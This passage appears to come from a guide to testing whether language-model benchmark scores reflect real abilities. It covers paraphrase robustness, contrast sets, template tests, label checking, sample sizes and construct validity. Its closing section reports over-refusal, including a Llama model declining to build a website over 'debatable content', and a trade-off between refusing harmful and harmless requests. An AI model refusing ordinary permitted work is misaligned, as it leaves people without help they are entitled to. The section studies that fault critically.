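Zhang and colleagues also tested smaller open models on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Post-training (the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant) raised Gemma 4 12B's score from 58.5% to 78.5%, while its worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5% to 40.7%. Qwen3.5-9B gained only 1.3 points from post-training, and its worst-tail degradation rose from 13.7% to 21.3%.

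Three versions of Olmo 3 show what can happen when developers choose training data by score. They started from the same checkpoint, and each was trained on a different data mixture in the next stage.

| Data mixture | Accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and reasoning | 43.1% | 5.2% | 16.1% |
| General text and questions with answers | 44.9% | 6.5% | 20.0% |
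| Final mixture, balancing both | 47.4% | 6.9% | 22.1% |

Across the three checkpoints, stability fell as accuracy on MMLU rose, so choosing by accuracy would have favoured the least stable version. Three checkpoints are too few to establish a rule, and the more accurate versions had more right answers to lose. But comparing checkpoints is closer to a developer's actual choice than comparing different companies' finished models.

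### Paraphrases that lower scores but keep the ranking

Paraphrasing a benchmark's questions tends to lower scores without changing the ranking of models much. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They tested 34 models on both versions. On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases, five did about as well and one did better.

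They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. It was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of pairs kept their order. Such high agreement is unsurprising, because the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87% and most pairs were too far apart to swap. The 34 models form 561 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 still allows 28 swaps. Most of these would presumably be between models with similar scores, and a buyer choosing between such models most needs the ranking to be right.

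Some of the fall in scores may come from paraphrases that changed a question's meaning, and Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge that the paraphrases need further checking by hand. The size of the fall also depends on the kind of rewording. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found that changing vocabulary lowered MMLU scores by 7.72 points on average, while changing sentence structure lowered them by only 1.64. The models' ranking on MMLU was again stable.

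Lunardi and colleagues also compared each model's accuracy with the share of questions on which it gave the same answer to every paraphrase. Among models with at least 16 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.79, which supports the idea that robustness comes with mastery. Among smaller models, it was −0.51. The researchers suggest that weak models may repeat the same answer because they only partly understand the question. Some of these models may simply pick the same option number every time, which would make them perfectly consistent whatever the question. In the paper's table of scores, six of the smaller models have almost identical scores on all six benchmarks, averaging 24%, as would be expected if each did this.

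Larger models are not reliably more robust either. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, larger models lost more points on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss, although this may be partly because weak models have less accuracy to lose. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy over several versions of a prompt. Across ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, it found no reliable relation between this gap and size. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, lost about as much accuracy as open models when the researchers altered words or added context, though it was relatively robust to padding. Paraphrases lowered accuracy comparatively little in that study.

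### New and altered arithmetic problems

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested whether memorisation contributed to high scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, which human solvers found about as difficult as the originals. Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it.

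The leading models of the time scored about the same on GSM1k as on GSM8K, so their accuracy carried over to new problems. But many lesser-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard did substantially worse on GSM1k. One would expect this if their developers had made choices that raised GSM8K scores more than they improved the models' arithmetic.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. New numbers change the right answer, so these versions test whether a model can work out the new answer, not whether it gives the same answer each time. The 25 models generally scored lower on these versions than on the originals, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible.

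A second set, GSM-NoOp, tests robustness more strictly by adding details that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185. Accuracy on this set fell by up to 65%. It fell significantly even for o1-preview, then one of the strongest models, and tended to fall further for newer models than for older ones.

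Mirzadeh and colleagues took the falls in accuracy on both sets as a sign that language models don't truly reason, but the evidence from the templates is weaker than they thought. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions of the questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change remained significant in only four models. But a comparison with only 100 original questions can miss small falls, so accuracy may also have fallen in the other 12 models. The retest also left out GSM-NoOp, closed models and recent models.

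*GSM-Agent* (2025) tested some newer models on problems adapted from GSM8K. OpenAI's o3 scored 68% and GPT-5 67%, but the models had to search for information before doing the sums, so these scores don't show whether they would still subtract the small kiwis. The tests by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang include even newer models, but they use meaningless words, which a model is less likely to use in a calculation than a number in the problem itself.

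### Which kinds of robustness rise with accuracy

Models with clearly higher benchmark scores usually also score higher on paraphrased questions, and among the leading models of 2024, high scores carried over to new questions of the same kind. In this sense robustness rises with accuracy, much as many image classifiers' accuracy on shifted data rose with their accuracy on the original data. Consistency also rises as models master a task, but it can differ by more than 20 points between models with nearly the same accuracy. A lead of a point or two on a leaderboard is therefore a poor reason to expect more consistent answers.

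More accurate language models aren't reliably better at keeping their answers steady when irrelevant text is added, and some training that raises scores makes individual answers less steady. This matters little to someone who needs only a good average over thousands of questions, since the gains and losses largely cancel out. It is a bigger problem when a single wrong answer can do harm, such as when a program acts on each answer before asking the next question.

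Low instability isn't always a good sign, though, since a model that ignored all context would have it too.

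## Building an auxiliary validation set

If the first three checks leave doubt about an ability, one can test for it directly with an auxiliary validation set. Building the set takes six steps, and their order matters because a choice made after seeing the results can decide which model looks best.

1. Name the ability and the behaviour that would show its absence.
2. Choose a source of items.
3. Write or select the items.
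4. Ask people who haven't seen any model's answers to check the labels, which are the answers recorded as right.
5. Fix the metric and the number of items before running any model.
6. Keep part of the set private.

Suppose the ability is context sensitivity, specifically following an exception to a rule. One item might read: "The library closes at 6 p.m. On Fridays it closes at 4 p.m. It is 5 p.m. on Friday. Is the library open?" The answer is no, but changing the 4 to an 8 makes it yes. A model that ignores the exception will say yes both times. Describing the failure this precisely helps because almost any mistake could count as a failure of "reasoning".

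An experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the first step, listing the abilities to test, provides much of the benefit. The paper introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software one ability at a time. In the experiment, 18 people had two hours to test a classifier that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The six who worked without help found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Six others received a list of abilities to test, such as negation and the order of events, and found 5.5. The last six also received tools for generating items, and found 6.2. With such small groups, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 could easily be chance, but the list alone more than doubled the number of bugs found.

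Items can come from four main sources:

| Source | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Small edits that change the right answer | Usually 1 to 3 minutes of an expert's time per item | Situations that the original benchmark lacks |
| Templates aimed at a suspected shortcut | Hours of design, then almost nothing per item | Shortcuts that nobody suspected, and the variety of ordinary language |
| Ordinary items selected using extra labels | Little if the labels exist, a lot if they don't | Unusual cases that the labels don't describe |
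| Failures recorded in use | Collecting, sorting and checking reports | Failures that users don't notice or report |

### Small edits that change the right answer

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner and colleagues (2020) had researchers who knew a benchmark well edit items from its test set by hand. The researchers altered each item as little as possible, but usually enough to change the right answer. For example, rewriting a few phrases turned a negative film review into a positive one. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model that relies on clues in the unchanged wording will get the edited versions wrong.

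They did this for ten datasets and tested a leading model of the time on each. The table shows four of the datasets. The last column gives the share of contrast sets in which the model got every item right, including the original.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited items | Whole sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Judging whether a film review is positive | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM | Judging whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
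| BoolQ | Answering yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| DROP | Answering questions that need arithmetic (scored with partial credit) | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |

Each IMDb set is a pair of opposite reviews, and 77.8% is about the lowest whole-pair score that the other two figures allow, since 93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0. If the model was about as accurate on the originals of these pairs as on the whole test, it almost never got both reviews in a pair wrong, and it gave both the same verdict in roughly a fifth of the pairs. Scores for whole sets are not comparable between datasets, because the sets differ in size. The BoolQ sets contain almost six items on average, so random guessing would get only about 2% of them entirely right, compared with 25% of the IMDb pairs.

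Writing a thousand edited items took about 17 to 50 hours for most datasets. Edits to test a program that analyses sentence structure took longer, about 15 minutes each. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", the last three words describe the demanding, but in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four describe the talks. The program scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark but got only 17.3% of pairs like this right, because it hardly ever changed its analysis when the words after "with" changed. An ordinary test would probably have missed this failure, since such sentences are too rare to affect the benchmark score much.

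Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't prove that a model has mastered a task, since nobody can write every possible edit.

Researchers also test newer models with edits like these. *Accept or Repair* (2026) includes tests on NQ-Swap, which replaces the answer in a passage with another of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. Automatic swaps take little effort, but they often make the passage false. A model that gives the true answer from memory is then marked wrong, which is fair only if the test is meant to measure whether the model follows the passage.

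*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests whether models understand what the form of a sentence implies. Given "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", a model must judge who provided the receipt. A second version swaps the names, which reverses the answer. GPT-5 interpreted most of the nine sentence forms correctly, while open models with 70 billion parameters struggled with some of them. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-5 chose between two options in a prompt, whereas the researchers scored the open models by the probability they assigned to each option.

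They also followed two OLMo 2 models through training. On BLiMP, an older test of whether models prefer grammatical sentences, the models reached about 80% after 50 billion tokens and gained only one or two points after that. Their CxMP scores kept rising until the end of training. A developer comparing the later checkpoints only on BLiMP would have seen almost none of this improvement.

### Templates aimed at a shortcut

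If you suspect that a model relies on a particular shortcut, you can write sentence patterns in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer and fill them with different words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models for natural language inference label a hypothesis as implied whenever all its words appear in the premise. This shortcut would lead a model to conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor. They found 2,158 examples in the MultiNLI training data where the shortcut gives the right answer and only 261 where it doesn't, so training did little to discourage it.

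Their test set, HANS, covers three versions of the shortcut. Each version has five templates where the shortcut works and five where it fails, with 1,000 items per template. McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the relevant sentence patterns in the training data, so that unfamiliar grammar wouldn't explain the errors. They tested four models, including BERT, which scored about 84% on MultiNLI. All four were nearly always right where the shortcut works, but mostly scored below 10% where it fails. Averaging the two halves would have given about 50%, the same as random guessing, so the scores need to be reported separately.

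CheckList also uses templates, and divides tests into three types:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple items with known answers.
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a typing error, and so measures robustness or consistency.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, and so measures context sensitivity.

The invariance and directional tests don't need labelled data, because the tester only needs to know how the answers before and after the change should be related.

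Commercial programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon misjudged the sentiment of 90% to 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". BERT failed 85% of these items but was right on 91.5% of the ordinary benchmark items that contained a negation, so testing it on those benchmark items alone would not have revealed the problem.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examines a shortcut in current language models, which often recommend walking to a nearby place even when the errand is to wash a car. Its benchmark, HOB, covers several such shortcuts and several kinds of unstated constraint. Fourteen models answered each question ten times. When the constraint was that something had to be present, like the car at the car wash, they averaged 61.5% correct, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds of constraint.

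### Ordinary items selected using extra labels

A benchmark may already contain suitable items. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) describes a general method for finding them. The method uses information about the items other than the right answer to define which ones are unusual, and keeps only those for the test.

They applied this to COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled the objects and the background. The task is to say whether a certain object, such as an aeroplane, is in the picture. Another object or background C counts as a cue for the target Y if

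E[Area(C) − Area(Y) | Y is present] > 0.05,

which means that in pictures containing the target, the cue covers, on average, at least 5% more of the picture than the target does. Sky is a likely cue for an aeroplane, and a dining table for a bowl. A hard positive contains the target without its usual cues, like the inside of an aeroplane cabin with no sky visible. A hard negative contains a cue without the target, like a dinner table without a bowl.

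A second method compares the picture's captions with captions of typical pictures of the target, so it finds unusual scenes rather than missing objects. The researchers used both methods for 12 targets, which gave 24 test sets. The table compares ordinary training with group DRO, which tries to improve a model's results on the group of training items where it does worst. The results are given as AUC, the probability that the model scores a random picture with the target higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The last row shows a similar comparison on the artificial waterbirds images, where the task is to tell two kinds of bird apart.

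| Test items | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with missing or misleading cues | 0.865 | 0.911 |
| Pictures of unusual scenes | 0.826 | 0.849 |
| Birds on the wrong background | 0.691 | 0.929 |

Group DRO gained 0.24 on the artificial images but only 0.05 and 0.02 on natural ones, so a developer who tested it only on waterbirds would have expected too much of it. The size of the gain also depends on the group information the method is given. Group DRO used groups defined by each target and its strongest cue, and these groups match the first row's definition of an unusual picture better than the second's.

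Ordinary training may also look worse here than it should, because Madras and Zemel chose the 12 targets, out of 171, where it showed the largest gap between unusual and average pictures. They also acknowledge that some unusual pictures can be found only by looking at them, since no label describes what makes them unusual.

The same approach works for questions put to language models. Gu and colleagues used clinicians' judgments, in place of COCO's labels, to pick out their 175 medical questions that need an image.

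### Failures recorded in use

People who use a model may notice failures that its testers didn't think of. Groh (2022) argues in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* that benchmarks are incomplete models of the real world, and that human intuition and expert knowledge can identify the features on which models systematically fail. Experts can use a log of real failures as a starting point.

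*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the car-wash question to a user of the social network Mastodon, who asked four language models about a car wash 50 metres away. All four told him to walk. The post spread widely, and a programmer then published a set of tests based on it. The developers of an interview-coaching program found that their system answered "drive" when the same question came after its usual instructions. The question alone may not reproduce the failure, so a log should keep the whole prompt. In *BrainBench* (2026), models averaged 40% on similar questions with unstated physical constraints, well below the 61.5% in *The Model Says Walk*, so a score on one such set is weak evidence of how often the failure occurs in general.

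A language model can search logs for failures that users didn't report. For *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4-nano read real conversations from the WildChat collection and labelled those in which the chatbot had ignored part of an instruction or broken a formatting rule. The researchers used these labels to test search programs, but the same method could supply items for testing chatbots. People would still need to check the labels, because the labelling model may miss the kinds of failure it is prone to itself.

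Logs also give a skewed picture of how common each failure is. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), which started from 5,302 GitHub reports about open language models, notes that what people report depends partly on a model's popularity and release date. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) compares tools that check proposed software changes for problems. One of its two tests uses problems that programmers fixed in real projects, and the other uses 50 changes in which experts had tried to mark every problem. The two tests ranked the tools similarly (a correlation of 0.69) by precision, the share of a tool's warnings that were right. But the rankings were unrelated (−0.05) on a measure that also counts missed problems. *CodeReviewBench* attributes this difference to programmers fixing only what matters to them at the time.

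Logs don't replace the other sources either. The team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment program had already added customers' bug reports to its tests when Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with it. The team devised about 30 new tests, ran about 20, and found many bugs it hadn't known about.

### Checking the labels

People who check labels should answer the items without seeing the recorded answer or any model's answer, because a fluent explanation might persuade them to accept a mistake. This step is especially important when a model wrote the items. For *CxMP*, researchers used a version of GPT-5 to write the sentences and help filter them, then tested GPT-5 on the result. Sentences that GPT-5 would misread might never have reached the test.

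Oba and Sugawara had native English speakers check 896 of their roughly 43,000 items. Three people answered each item, and the majority agreed with the label on 96.65%. This looks reassuring, but the results for two of the nine sentence forms show that the problems are concentrated:

| Items | Number checked | Majority agreed with the label | All three gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine forms | 896 | 96.65% | 83.59% |
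| "The one who gave the gift is ..." | 112 | 100% | 89.29% |
| "She kicked at the ball" | 56 | 67.86% | 44.64% |

The last row tests whether a reader understands that kicking "at" a ball leaves it unclear whether the kick succeeded. These items were 6% of those checked but account for 18 of the 30 labels that the majority rejected. In one model family, larger models scored higher on most of the sentence forms but not on this one. The cause might equally be a weakness in the models or faulty labels, so the safest course is to leave these items out of the total until someone resolves the disagreements.

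Wrong labels lower a model's score more when it has to get both items in a pair right. If 5% of the labels are wrong and no pair has two wrong labels, a perfect model would score 95% on items but only 90% on pairs.

### Scoring pairs instead of items

Suppose the two versions of the library question form one of 200 pairs in which changing one sentence reverses a yes-or-no answer. A model that ignores the sentence gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets exactly one right in every pair. It scores 50% on the 400 items but 0% on pairs, which count only if both answers are right. A model that guesses at random also scores about 50% on items, but about 25% on pairs.

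Even at higher scores, models with the same item accuracy can differ widely in pair accuracy. A model with 80% item accuracy makes 80 errors. It gets 120 of the 200 pairs (60%) right if the errors fall in 80 different pairs, and 160 (80%) if both items are wrong in 40 pairs. In general, a model with item accuracy a ≥ 0.5 has a pair accuracy between 2a − 1 and a.

| Model with 80% item accuracy | Both right | One right | Neither right |
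|---|---|---|---|
| Errors all in different pairs | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Errors independent of each other | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Errors always together | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The first model gives the same answer to both versions in 40% of the pairs, so it often fails to act on the changed sentence. The last model always changes its answer but swaps the two correct answers in 20% of the pairs, perhaps because it misinterprets the exception. These failures need different fixes, so all three columns are worth reporting.

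When an edit to a question should not change the correct answer, it is useful to count how often the model's answer changes. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), which edits logic questions, reports this count alongside accuracy, because accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change.

### How many items the set needs

The number of items depends on the smallest difference that would matter. Suppose two models are each right about 80% of the time, and each answers n independent items. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

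√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n).

A gap of 5 points equals two standard errors when the standard error is 0.025, which requires 512 items. But if the true gap is 5 points, the measured gap will exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,000 items.

You need fewer items to compare two models if both answer the same items and you compare them item by item, because items that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap. Let s be the share of items that exactly one model gets right, and d the gap between their scores. With n items, the standard error of the gap is √((s − d²)/n). If only the first model is right on 10% of the items and only the second is right on 5%, s is 15% and d is 5 points, so about 240 items are enough to make the gap two standard errors.

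These formulas assume that the items are independent. The two versions of a library question are not, so each of the 200 pairs should count as one unit. If two models each get about 70% of pairs right and disagree on 15% of them, two standard errors of the difference between their scores come to about 5.4 points. The set can distinguish a model that ignores exceptions from one that follows most of them, but not two models that are 3 points apart.

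A validation set built from templates can have many items but few kinds of sentence. HANS has 30,000 items but only 30 templates, and BERT's accuracy depended heavily on the template. It scored 39% on one kind of sentence where the word-overlap shortcut fails and 0% on another. With a thousand more items from one template, we could measure accuracy on that template more precisely, but we would still know little about how the model handles other sentences.

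Fixing the metric and the number of items in advance also removes the temptation to add items until a favoured model leads, or to switch from scoring pairs to scoring items because the result looks better. The plan should also specify which items to exclude, such as those on which the label checkers disagree.

### Keeping part of the set private

Once a set is public, developers can train on it or on items like it, which can change the results a lot. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples to the training data, made from the same templates as HANS but with no identical items. With one partial exception, the models then did very well on HANS.

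Some of this improvement carried over to a separate set of object comparisons that used different words. But when the researchers left some templates out of the added data, the results on those templates were mixed, and in one case BERT scored 0%. If the public and private parts had come from the same templates, the private score would not have shown this failure. The private part should therefore have its own templates or source texts, and it should be large enough to use alone. With 100 private pairs, two standard errors of the difference between two models scoring near 70% would be about 13 points if they answered separate pairs, or about 8 points if they answered the same pairs and disagreed on 15% of them.

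### Common faults and how they show

An edit can leave traces that reveal the answer. In the library example, if 4 p.m. always went with "no" and 8 p.m. with "yes", a model could answer from the changed sentence alone. Deleting the rest of the item, as in the second check, would reveal this. Varying the time of the visit prevents the problem, because the library is then sometimes open before a 4 p.m. closing and sometimes shut after an 8 p.m. one. HOB's makers found a related problem when they checked 100 of its pairs. Only four met their later standard for a minimal edit, and the two versions differed in length by 10 words on average. One version of the car-wash question asked how to get the car there, which is a different question. They conclude that HOB shows how widespread the shortcut is, but that measuring whether models respond to the constraint itself requires better-controlled pairs.

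Wrong labels show up when careful readers disagree with them, as they did with kicking "at" a ball. They can also show up when several otherwise strong models give the same "wrong" answer. Those items should be rechecked, along with some that the models got right, by someone who doesn't know which are which. If only the items the models got "wrong" were rechecked, corrections could only raise the models' scores.

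Items may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the ability, in which case people find them harder too. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of their datasets, and nobody answered items they had written. On IMDb, human accuracy fell by 0.4 points on the edited items and the model's fell by 9.6, so extra difficulty explains little of the model's drop. On Quoref, which tests whether readers can tell who a pronoun refers to, human accuracy fell by 6.8 points and the model's score fell by 15.1, so extra difficulty may explain part of the model's drop.

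When people also find the items difficult, the pattern of errors can help show whether a model relies on a shortcut. Crowd workers scored only 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in another study. But they did about equally well on items where the shortcut works (75%) and items where it fails (77%), whereas the models did far worse where it fails. General difficulty can't explain that gap in the models' scores.

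Finally, a set can be biased against one model because its makers chose items that model had failed. Suppose two models each miss 20% of a large pool of items, and their errors are unrelated. If you keep only the items the first model missed, it scores 0% and the second scores 80%. A sign of this bias is that one model scores far below others of similar general ability, but scores about as well as they do on new items written to the same specification. To avoid it, Gardner and colleagues wrote their edits without looking at model outputs, though they consider it acceptable to try a model on a few early examples to decide which abilities to test. Failures from a log have the same bias if they all come from one model, so it is better to use them as a guide for writing new items than to copy them into the set. Even a set without these faults may not measure the intended ability, so its makers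 need separate evidence that it does.

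## Showing that the set measures the missing ability

Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark but gets only 55% of the library pairs right. It may be ignoring exceptions to rules, but it may also be bad at comparing times of day, or it may reply with a paragraph when the scoring program accepts only "yes" or "no". The claim that the model lacks an ability the benchmark didn't measure depends on four premises, and each needs its own evidence.

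| Premise | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The ability matters in use | Logged failures, or experts' accounts of what goes wrong without it |
| The benchmark does not isolate it | The scoring rule, scores without the context, and comparisons across models |
| The new set does isolate it | Expert review of the items, and agreement with other tests of the same ability |
| The gap is not general difficulty | Control items that differ only in the ability, and scores adjusted for general ability |

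Control items for the library set could use the same times without the exception: "The library closes at 4 p.m. It is 5 p.m. Is it open?" If the model gets 95% of these right, it can compare times and answer in the right format, so trouble with those skills doesn't explain its low score on the pairs.

### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists have long had this problem because they can't measure traits like openness to experience directly. They distinguish several kinds of evidence for construct validity, and four are especially useful here.

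| Kind | Test |
|---|---|
| Content validity | Do experts agree that the items cover every part of the ability and need little else? |
| Convergent validity | Do models that do well on the set also do well on other tests of the same ability? |
| Discriminant validity | Does the set agree less with tests of other abilities? |
| Criterion validity | Do models with higher scores fail less often in use? |

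Content validity alone is not enough, because models may not answer the way experts expect. In Gu and colleagues' study, for instance, clinicians had judged certain medical questions impossible to answer without the images, but GPT-5 still scored above chance when the images were removed.

Convergent validity is not enough either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. But if both agree just as closely with a history quiz, their agreement with each other is no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

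### What benchmark makers report

Many benchmark makers offer no such evidence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from the 2018–2024 proceedings of six leading conferences. A team of 29 experts answered 21 questions about each. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that their benchmark was valid, and the reviewers found weaknesses in nearly every paper. Common ones were:

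- **Disputed definitions.** Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness".
- **Artificial tasks.** Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- **Convenient items.** 12.3% took all their items from whatever data was readily available. Questions from an exam that bans calculators, for instance, use easy numbers, so they can't show how a model handles large ones.
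- **Missing statistics.** Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- **Few comparisons.** Only 35.2% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, and 32.4% with human performance.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative items, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for models having seen the items, use statistics, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. The advice to measure only the ability is especially relevant to an auxiliary validation set. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks require a specific output format, which is difficult for some models, so Bean and colleagues suggest testing that skill separately.

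They also apply their advice to GSM8K. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but find it less clear that its scores measure logical reasoning. An analysis of the models' errors might have clarified what the problems test, but GSM8K's makers had not published one.

The percentages are approximate. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. And a paper that reports no evidence of validity may still describe a valid benchmark.

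### Whether benchmarks with the same label agree

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested convergent and discriminant validity. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it claims to measure. Four of the labels were capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven were safety concepts, such as bias and refusal. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares how the two benchmarks rank the models. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

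They first excluded eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. Four barely separated the best models from average ones, and the other four mostly tested whether models followed the answer format. In one of these, bAbI, the instructions required a one-word reply, although 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers such as "west north". On those questions, 47 of the models scored zero.

Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, only summarisation stood apart from the other capability labels. Outside summarisation, two benchmarks with the same label agreed no more closely, on average, than two with different labels. A model's rank on one reasoning benchmark therefore predicted its rank on another about as well as it predicted its rank on a knowledge benchmark.

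Safety benchmarks that shared a label (bias, refusal or safety detection) often correlated weakly, or even negatively, with each other. Correlations within a label averaged 0.29 lower for safety concepts than for capabilities.

Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers. They hid a fifth of the answers to a pair of benchmarks and predicted them using either one ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. If the benchmarks measure different things, separate scores should predict better. For a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, separate scores raised the AUC by only 0.011 on average, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks.

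These results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. The open models alone ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and large differences in overall ability across that range could hide smaller differences in particular skills.

### When format matters more than concept

Two benchmarks can also agree because they ask or score questions in the same way. Desai and colleagues predicted how closely each pair of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would agree, based on whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a score format. The formats were multiple choice, short answers that must match exactly, and free text that a language model judges. Sharing a format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a concept.

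With format reduced to two categories, judged answers and all others, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. This result is harder to interpret because format and concept were nearly the same variable. All but one of the refusal benchmarks used a judge, and none of the benchmarks for other concepts did.

The bias benchmarks give clearer evidence. Models' ranks on the gender and race items of a single benchmark agreed far more closely, by an average of 0.72, than their ranks on the gender items of different benchmarks. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, a model's rank on gender items should match from one benchmark to another.

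If scores on the library set agree only with scores on other sets of yes-or-no questions, the set may be measuring how well models answer yes-or-no questions. The makers of a new set can guard against this by testing the ability in at least two formats.

### The relabelling test

Desai and colleagues also tested whether individual benchmarks have the right label. Anyone with scores for enough models can run their relabelling test:

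1. Before looking at the scores, write down the set's current label and a rival label.
2. Collect the same models' scores on the set and on several benchmarks with each label.
3. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the set and each of those benchmarks, and ignore any minus signs.
4. Average the correlations for each label, then subtract the current label's average from the rival's.
5. Repeat the calculation 5,000 times, each time drawing whole families of models at random, with replacement. The middle 95% of the results gives the margin of error.

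Step 3 ignores minus signs because two benchmarks that rank models in opposite orders are still closely related. Step 5 draws whole model families because models from the same family tend to score alike.

Suppose the library set has correlations of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 with three benchmarks for the use of context, and 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 with three for reasoning. The averages are 0.55 and 0.70, a difference of 0.15. If the margin of error around that difference excludes zero, the set agrees more closely with the reasoning benchmarks, and its makers should doubt the label "context sensitivity".

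BBQ, a test of social bias, had the same result. Its accuracy score agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (margin 0.07 to 0.23). One item reads, "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

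Another bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, was more strongly related to knowledge benchmarks, by 0.14, though the relation was negative. Models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and score lower if their predictions differ by race or gender. A model with more knowledge of actual inequality may therefore score worse.

The test doesn't prove that BBQ measures reasoning. Bias benchmarks agree so little with one another that one could fail the test merely because general ability affects its scores, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this effect. Still, the result and the wording of the items together give good reason not to treat BBQ accuracy as a measure of bias alone.

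### Over-refusal

Over-refusal sets are the best example of sets that measure something an older kind of benchmark missed. A refusal benchmark consists of harmful requests and gives credit for declining them, so a model that declined every request would get full marks. Such a model would be useless, and milder forms of the fault do occur. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports a Llama model that declined to create a website because it would feature "debatable content". Researchers therefore built sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a model scores well on them by answering.

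In Desai and colleagues' data, models that ranked higher at refusing harmful requests tended to rank lower at answering harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42 between rankings on the two kinds of benchmark. The correlation was −0.51 among models released before October 2024 and −0.30 among newer ones. With a different judge, it was −0.48 for the full group.

Refusal benchmarks contain no harmless requests, so they don't measure the ability to answer them. But choosing models by refusal score still tends to favour models that lack this ability, because more cautious models refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. If the relation is roughly linear, a model two standard deviations above average at refusing harmful requests will be, on average, about 0.8 standard deviations below average at answering harmless ones.

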